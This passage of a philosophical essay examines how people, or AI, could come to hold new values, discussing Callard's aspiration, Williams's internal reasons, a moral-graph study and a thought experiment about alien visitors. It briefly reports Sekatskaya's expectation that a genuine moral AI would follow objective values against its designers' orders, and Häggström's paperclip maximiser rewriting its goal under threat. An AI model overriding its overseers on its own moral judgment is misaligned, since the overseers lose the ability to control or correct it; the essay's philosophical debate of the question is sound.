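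GPT-4 also wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. In one, a person moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity after realising that both were about achievement and personal growth. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. The researchers count a value as wiser if it clarifies what was important about the old one, or balances it with other important things, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that context. When a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers added a link between the two values. The resulting network, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 links.

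| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Completed a values card | 97% |
| Felt that the process represented them well | 89.1% |
| Thought their own value had a fair position in the graph | 89% |
| Gained respect for other participants | 75.2% |
| Learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

The participants' judgments were also fairly consistent, since the graph contained only one small loop, in which each value counted as wiser than the one before it and the first counted as wiser than the last.

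The study also offers a partial answer to McGrath's question about identifying experts. Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values using PageRank, a method for ranking web pages, under which a value scores well if people judge it wiser than other values that score well. The value most often expressed by women who had had or considered an abortion, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the ranking as more people gave judgments, although nobody had chosen these women as experts beforehand. This is encouraging because it shows that others came to favour the value of people with relevant experience, but it doesn't show that the value was correct.

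The fairness result comes closest to testing whether people endorse a value as wiser than their own. Participants saw their own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% said that theirs was in a fair position. An appendix describes the same figure as the share who endorsed the wiser value *ahead of their own*, which is a different claim, because a person can think a vote was fair and still disagree with the result. The stories are also a weakness, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A useful check would be to show another group equally persuasive stories in which people moved in the opposite direction.

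Klingefjord and colleagues hope that the method could eventually work with a superintelligent AI. The AI would add new values and links to the graph, and humans, or weaker AI systems that humans could check, would judge whether each link was a real gain in wisdom. The AI could then develop its own morality in steps that people could inspect. People could follow the argument for each change and endorse it, which makes this approach more promising than asking them to accept a finished moral theory.

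But small mistakes could add up. If people judged each link correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that they judged all of the first 20 links correctly would be about 36%. The study found some evidence that its judgments are consistent over one step. Longer chains need more research, according to the study.

The definition of "wiser" also limits which values the method could discover. A new value has to clarify or balance something that people already care about. If it directs them to a different fundamental good, Klingefjord and colleagues call this a "shift in focus" and do not count it as a gain. A value like those Hartmann described, which nobody had yet felt, might therefore never enter the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the graph may do poorly in situations where no human has become wise. It also contains only values that Americans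 expressed during a process that typically took about 15 minutes.

When the three researchers published the study, they were already training a model on a larger moral graph, but did not yet know whether people would prefer to use it. In 2025 they and others extended the approach in a proposal called "full-stack alignment", which concerns the values of both institutions and AI systems. They argue for richer models of human values, but do not test whether people can recognise a moral truth that contradicts the beliefs they are surest of.

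## How a being comes to hold a value it lacked

Someone who believes that certain funerals are wrong because the visitors say so may still not mind them. She stays away, as she might avoid a food on her doctor's advice, but she would go back tomorrow if the visitors took back their claim. To share the visitors' value, she would have to care about whatever veth damages. It is hard to explain how anyone could have a reason to start caring about something new.

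*The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) states the puzzle as a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. A person's new value either follows from the values she already has or it doesn't. If it follows, she has only worked out what her old values implied and hasn't really changed. If it doesn't, nothing she cared about gave her a reason to adopt it, so she has changed by accident or through someone else's influence and didn't bring about the change herself.

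Suppose a man values his health and comes to value swimming because it keeps him fit. He has found a means to something he already wanted. If he used to hate swimming, he could also have resolved the conflict by caring less about his health, so we need to know why he didn't. If health mattered more to him, his old values determined his choice. If it didn't, he seems to have chosen on a whim. Working out what one's values imply may take years and may make someone a very different person. Callard accepts this, but asks how the man came to value health in the first place, and the same dilemma arises. Eventually we get back to an infant who is in no position to choose any values.

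Sharon Street could accept the first half of the dilemma, because she thinks people discover moral truths mainly by working out what their values imply. It is a bigger problem for someone like Hartmann, who thinks people can come to feel a value that nothing in their previous outlook contained.

Deciding that one *ought* to hold a value isn't enough to make one hold it. In one of Callard's examples, a woman is indifferent to a kind of political activism. She concludes that her feminist values require her to care about it, and so thinks she isn't as she should be, but she remains indifferent.

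### Owen Wingrave and internal reasons

Bernard Williams (1979), in *Internal and external reasons*, argued that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with what already motivates them. An internal reason is one that a person could reach by sound deliberation from their existing motives, which include loyalties, projects and patterns of emotion as well as desires. People can be wrong about their internal reasons. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he doesn't.

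Williams's main example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family want him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. Nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, however carefully he thought about it. His family might still insist that there is a reason for him to enlist, and they would then be claiming that he has an *external* reason. Williams's argument against such reasons goes roughly like this:

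1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, it must be possible for him to enlist for that reason.
2. An external reason can't move him by itself, since it applies to him whatever his motives are. He would first have to believe in it.
3. If he came to believe that family honour was a reason to enlist, he would gain a new motive.
4. For the reason to have been there all along, he would have to reach this belief by considering the matter correctly, and not because a rousing speech had carried him away.
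5. Correct deliberation has to start from motives he already has. If it could lead him from those to enlisting, his reason was internal after all. If it couldn't, he has no rational way to arrive at the belief.

Williams concludes that the family's claim is false, incoherent, or a misleading way to say something else. The family can call Owen selfish, or say that things would be better if he enlisted. But if they mean that Owen is being irrational, Williams calls this "bluff".

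Step 5 repeats Callard's dilemma, and its force depends largely on what counts as deliberation. Williams defines deliberation broadly. It includes imagining a situation more vividly, which may lead someone to gain or lose a desire, and he sees "no fixed boundaries" between rational thought and conversion. This breadth makes his view more plausible but harder to test, because nearly anything a person might come to care about could turn out to be something she can reach by deliberating from her present motives.

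Most humans want to avoid serious wrongs, so on this view they already have an internal reason to look into the report about veth. Williams also allows that someone may act on a trusted authority's word that there is *some* reason, without knowing what it is. He treats such cases as secondary to the basic case, in which a person acts on the particular consideration itself. If nothing in human motivation connects with what veth does, humans have no reason of that basic kind to avoid it. This doesn't show that veth isn't wrong, since Williams leaves open how reasons relate to what people ought to do. But realists who think moral standards give everyone a reason to comply have to find a mistake in his argument.

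### Seeing a reason by conversion

John McDowell, the sensibility theorist, thinks the mistake is in step 5, which assumes that people can come to consider a matter correctly only by deliberating from motives they already have. In *Might there be external reasons?* (1995), he points out that ethical considerations don't move some people, and that Williams's view implies such people have no ethical reasons unless they have some motivation those considerations could engage. McDowell accepts that perhaps no argument could persuade them, but he denies that people have a reason only if argument could lead them to accept it. Cadilha (2019), in *An Unrealistic Account of Moral Reasons*, quotes him as saying that these people need a transition "to deliberating correctly, not one effected by deliberating correctly".

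Suppose a man finds a dropped wallet and sees no reason to return it. On McDowell's account there is a reason, and the man would see it if he had had a decent upbringing, just as people with some musical education hear things in a quartet that others miss. To see it now, he may need something like a conversion. This seems a good reply to step 5, since a short-sighted man who puts on glasses sees a road sign correctly even though he didn't reason his way to seeing it.

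But Owen's family could likewise tell him that he would see the force of family honour if he were a better person, and after two years in a good regiment he might agree. McDowell can answer that the wallet gives the man a reason and that family honour gives Owen none, but he needs a separate moral argument to show this. Cadilha notes that McDowell offers no external test for whether someone sees a situation rightly and considers the search for one a fantasy. Cadilha also objects that McDowell's view seems to make grasping moral reasons a matter of luck, since it depends on having had the right parents.

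Faulkner (2019), in *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion*, gives a more exact account, on which a change is a conversion only if the new way of thinking yields judgments that the person could neither see to be true nor reach by reasoning from her old one. Saul set out for Damascus to arrest the followers of Jesus, and nothing in his outlook would have led him to preach on their behalf. He also did not choose to change. Conversion can therefore give someone a really new value, but it falls under the second half of Callard's dilemma because the change happens to the person.

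### Whether knowing what is wrong is enough

Williams's claim is about which reasons people have. *Motivational* internalism is the separate claim that a sincere moral judgment always brings some motivation with it. If a friend said that eating meat was wrong and then ordered a steak without any reluctance, most people would doubt that she meant it. Internalists can accept that people often do what they believe is wrong when they are tempted or tired, because the motivation doesn't have to be strong enough to determine what they do.

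Externalists reply that an amoralist could know that stealing is wrong and not care. They also point to people with severe depression, who may lose all motivation to help others while still believing they should. Internalists usually say that when the amoralist calls stealing wrong, he means only that *other* people call it wrong. They can account for depression by limiting their claim to people in a normal state of mind, though the more such exceptions they allow, the closer they come to externalism.

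On the internalist view, humans who feel nothing about veth and have no general wish to avoid wrongdoing could not judge that veth is wrong without acquiring the motivation to avoid it. Internalism does not explain how they would acquire that motivation.

The issue matters a great deal for a being whose motivation is very unlike ours. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, discusses a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon had argued that an AI that intelligent could also reason about ethics, and that this would be enough to avert a catastrophe. Häggström replies that if something prompted the AI to consider whether preserving ecosystems was a better goal, it would nearly always keep its own, because its only standard for comparing the two would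 be the number of paperclips.

Häggström describes one exception. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip maker changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. The paperclip maker calculates that accepting will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. It now has a new final goal, adopted to serve the old one, so Callard seems slightly too quick to say that nothing really changes in such cases. But the paperclip maker made the change without seeing anything good about ecosystems, and would have adopted the goal of destroying them on the same terms.

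Häggström argues that moral realism would move this AI only if any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn the true morality and knowing it would compel the agent to act accordingly. He doubts that realism and both of these conditions hold, but doesn't rule it out. The second condition is much stronger than motivational internalism, the view that moral judgments bring at least some motivation. Under internalism, an AI could still have a faint inclination to spare humans and a far stronger one to turn them into paperclips.

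Sekatskaya is more hopeful in *Against Coercion* (November 2026). If there are objective moral truths, discovering them may be like proving theorems, where a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial would all reach the same result. She thinks this gives humans and AI "a decent chance" of agreeing about values. She also expects an AI that is a genuine moral agent to follow the objective values even when its designers order it not to.

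The comparison with mathematics supports the first of these expectations better than the second, because agreeing on a theorem doesn't involve wanting anything. Sekatskaya herself stresses that recognising an obligation doesn't force anyone to fulfil it, and that free agents can choose to do wrong. Her prediction therefore depends on what makes something a genuine moral agent. If genuine moral agents care about the good by definition, the paperclip maker isn't one, and we still need to know how it could become one.

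### Playing chess for sweets

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) gives an example of someone acquiring a value. A clever seven-year-old has no interest in chess but badly wants sweets. An adult offers her sweets for playing once a week, with extra if she wins, and makes winning difficult but possible. At first she has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. In time she may come to enjoy the analysis, the strategic imagination and the contest. MacIntyre calls these *internal* goods, because people can get them only by playing chess or something very like it. Once she cares about them, she would gain nothing by cheating.

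In a way, the child escapes the dilemma. She had a reason to play each game because she already valued sweets, but her love of chess doesn't follow from her love of sweets. By playing, she learned something she couldn't have learned from an argument. But she never aimed to love chess. The adult aimed at that for her, so the example mainly explains how one being can bring another to hold a value, and only partly how a being can do this for itself.

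The method also needs an existing practice. Faulkner retells the philosopher Jonathan Lear's account of the Crow, whose warriors showed courage by planting a stick in the ground during battle and refusing to retreat from it. After the Crow moved to a reservation and their wars ended, a man could still push a stick into the ground, but the act no longer meant anything.

### Choosing an experience that will change you

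Suppose the child were an adult, and somebody told her that chess would change what she cared about. She might want to work out in advance whether the change would be worth it. The usual method, as Faulkner summarises it, is to assign a probability and a value to each possible outcome and choose the action with the highest expected value. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that this method fails for some of life's biggest choices.

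A woman deciding whether to have a first child rates her present life at 60 out of 100. She thinks parenthood has an 80% chance of going well and a 20% chance of going badly. If she would rate the good outcome at 80 and the bad one at 20, the expected value is 68, and she should have the child. If she would rate the good outcome at only 65, the expected value is 56, and she shouldn't. Paul argues that she can't know which figures to use, because she can learn what having a child is like for her only by having one.

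The experience may also change her preferences. Perhaps she now rates even a happy life as a parent at 40, but would rate the same life at 90 once she was living it. The method has no rule for choosing between the two ratings. Paul's other examples are a person blind from birth who could gain sight through an operation, and a human who could become a vampire. Hearing that every vampire is delighted with the change doesn't help the human much, because the change itself may have caused the delight.

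The argument is less damaging when a decision doesn't depend on the exact figures. Someone who is sure she would rate parenthood between 75 and 95, both before and after having a child, can go ahead without knowing more. But the argument seems right about choices that could completely change a person's standards.

Callard thinks it is a mistake to look for one moment of decision. Thomason (2019) explains in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"* that people who become parents first spend time with other people's children, imagine having their own and read about it. By the time they say "let's go for it", they have already begun to change.

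### The music student

Callard calls this kind of effort *aspiration*, the rational process by which people work to care about something new. Her main example involves two students in a music appreciation class. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, names them Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and would be happy to get it without ever coming to like music. Jane wants the grade too, but she would refuse any shortcut that didn't also help her to appreciate music. Her progress might go like this:

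1. A concert gives her an inkling that there is something in classical music that she can't yet hear.
2. She signs up for the class, though she can't say to her own satisfaction what she expects to get from it.
3. The symphonies bore her, so she promises herself chocolate for listening a little longer, and pinches herself to stay awake. A music lover wouldn't need to do either.
4. She relies on her teacher to tell her whether she is listening well, because she can't judge this herself.
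5. She needs less and less help, like a child learning to ride a bicycle.
6. She listens for the sake of the music, and can now see what she had been after all along.

At step 3, Jane would exaggerate her love of music if she gave its value as her whole reason for listening. But if she mentioned only the grade and the chocolate, she would be giving Brad's reason instead of her own. Callard thinks that Jane acts on a single reason with two faces. One is the grade or the chocolate, which appeals to her now. The other is the value of music, which she will fully grasp only if she becomes the person she hopes to be. Callard calls this a *proleptic* reason, in which the grade or the chocolate stands in for the fuller reason Jane hopes to gain.

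Callard then argues that the dilemma assumes the earlier self must set the standards for the later one. The new self has to be connected to the old one and also have a value that doesn't derive from it, and these requirements conflict only under that assumption. In aspiration, the later self sets the standards. Jane's efforts succeed to the extent that they bring her closer to hearing music as a music lover does, whether or not they satisfy what she wants today.

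On Callard's account, Jane's present thoughts and desires cause her to go to the concert hall, and only the standard for judging her efforts lies in the future. Callard doesn't claim that the future causes the past. Jane is still finding out why she is doing what she does, whereas someone who finishes work early to have an entertaining evening already knows why, even if he hasn't decided between a film and a party.

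### Whether aspiration needs a new kind of reason

Katsafanas agrees that people do all this but doubts that proleptic reasons are needed to explain it, and gives a personal example. Katsafanas used to hate running but liked being outside, clearing the mind and facing a challenge. Running became less painful with practice, and new attractions appeared, such as a sense of control over fatigue. Eventually Katsafanas loved running for its own sake. Katsafanas had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, and the balance between them gradually changed.

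Many people probably come to love things this way, but Jane's case differs in that she wouldn't accept a substitute that gave her the grade and the chocolate without the music. The early reasons for running would have been equally good reasons to swim if swimming had cleared the mind just as well. Katsafanas can reply that Jane has one more ordinary desire, to appreciate music, even if she can't say much about what that involves. People often act for reasons they understand poorly. Someone arguing with a friend may know what the quarrel is about but be unaware of the jealousy behind it.

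Katsafanas also argues that a reason can have two inseparable parts without being a special kind of reason. A good tennis player wants an opponent who might beat her, and she also wants to win. She wouldn't be satisfied by beating a child, or by making things harder for herself by putting stones in her shoes. We don't need a new theory to explain how her two aims combine into one.

Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, similarly complains that Callard uses a two-faced reason where a partial grasp of an ordinary reason would be enough. Wolfson adds that Callard's aspirants seem to respect their pursuits only intellectually, without really desiring them. This is a fair criticism of the examples, since most people who learn to love music enjoy some of it from the beginning.

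If the critics are right, Jane's reason may be internal. Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, says it isn't, because learning to value something new is not a way to satisfy the values one already has. But Jane already wants to appreciate music, and Williams counted a person's projects among her motives. Brad, who has no such wish, doesn't seem to have a proleptic reason. Even if Callard is right to call these reasons external, they apply only to people who have already begun to care, so they are not the kind that Owen's family needed.

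Thomason notes that, in practice, trying to like something can be hard to tell apart from pretending to like it. Someone in a yoga class may not know whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so, and her friends may not know either. People also change without trying to. A man who gets up early to exercise because he has no other time may find a year later that he has become a morning person.

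Giving the later self so much authority also creates a problem. Suppose Jane could become a music lover or join a sect that teaches its members to despise music. Either later self would approve of the steps that led to her. Something must make the music lover the better guide, and the obvious answer is that music is worth loving. Callard considers the suggestion that the value itself guides Jane, but replies that pinching oneself is normally a sign of *not* appreciating music, and counts as a response to music's value only because of the appreciation it leads to. This seems right about Jane, but it doesn't explain why becoming a music lover is better than joining the sect.

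Callard says that nobody can aspire to be a gangster, because aspiration aims at something good and being a gangster has no such value. Thomason worries that this makes her idea of a good too moralistic. A possible counterexample is the rock band Motörhead, which wanted to be the dirtiest band in the world and apparently worked hard at it. However that case is decided, Callard's restriction means that whether a person is aspiring or corrupting herself depends on whether the value is real. A realist can accept this, but the person can't check beforehand whether the value is real, and the process will have shaped the self that could check afterwards.

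### Teachers, examples and practices from another species

Katsafanas observes that Callard's aspirants all pursue values that somebody else already holds, so they have models to learn from. No human could be the model for veth, but the visitors could supply some of what an aspirant needs.

The visitors could provide teachers who care about veth. But Jane's teacher can tell she is improving from reactions that human listeners share, such as wincing at a wrong note. A visitor would know how its own young behave when they begin to mind veth, and might not recognise the same progress in a human. It could test its pupils on unfamiliar funerals, but a pupil might pass without minding veth, since the anthropologists, who don't mind it, have already learned to predict many of the visitors' verdicts.

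*Examples* would be harder to supply. Scheler thought that people learn values from exemplary persons, and an aspirant tries to act like someone who already has the value. Nobody has ever met a human who minded veth, so a human pupil would have to imagine one, with human friends and griefs. The first people to try would have to guess, but if one succeeded, the next would have a human example to follow, so this difficulty should shrink with time.

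*Practices* may be the most useful route to a new value, because a learner can start without any inkling of the value, as MacIntyre's child did. Aspiration requires an inkling, which the anthropologists never got. The visitors could pay humans to help with their funerals for a few years, and some of the helpers might begin to see what the visitors value in them. If the helpers kept to the visitors' rules after the payments stopped, even when nobody was watching, that would be encouraging, although habit could produce the same result. Children who grew up among both species would have a better chance, since their upbringing would be something like the one McDowell describes, but their parents would have to agree to it before anyone knew whether the value was real.

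People can sometimes learn a new value without a living model. When the Crow's way of life collapsed, their chief, Plenty Coups, had a dream about the chickadee, a bird that learns from others. According to Faulkner, the Crow took from it a new understanding of courage, as listening to others and learning what they had to do to keep their land. But they were extending a virtue they already prized, and they trusted dreams for guidance. Humans might likewise need a value of their own that they could extend towards the visitors'. Respect for the dead could be a starting point for the funerals, though it is hard to see how it would extend to rice.

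This assumes that humans can have the emotion that veth merits. If they can't, a pupil who pinches herself at funerals would make no progress, however many she attended. On Callard's account, such efforts count as a response to a value because they develop into appreciation of it, but hers never would. She would have no way to know this, because being incapable might feel exactly like being a beginner.

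She might keep the visitors' rule anyway out of loyalty to her teacher, but the value she held would then be friendship. Or she might find a similar emotion that partly replaced the one she lacked. Similarly, a deaf woman can come to love concerts for the vibrations in the floor and the sight of the players, and people could argue at length about whether she loves the same thing as the rest of the audience.

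The visitors might also be able to give her the missing emotion by surgery. If they operated on her against her will, her new value would be in no sense her own work. If she had studied with them for years and asked for the operation in order to understand, the operation would be much more like the last stage of an aspiration. But like Paul's blind person, she would be unable to say beforehand how much the change was worth. Afterwards she would probably be glad she had done it, whether the surgeons had enabled her to see a wrong or had only given her a horror of certain funerals.
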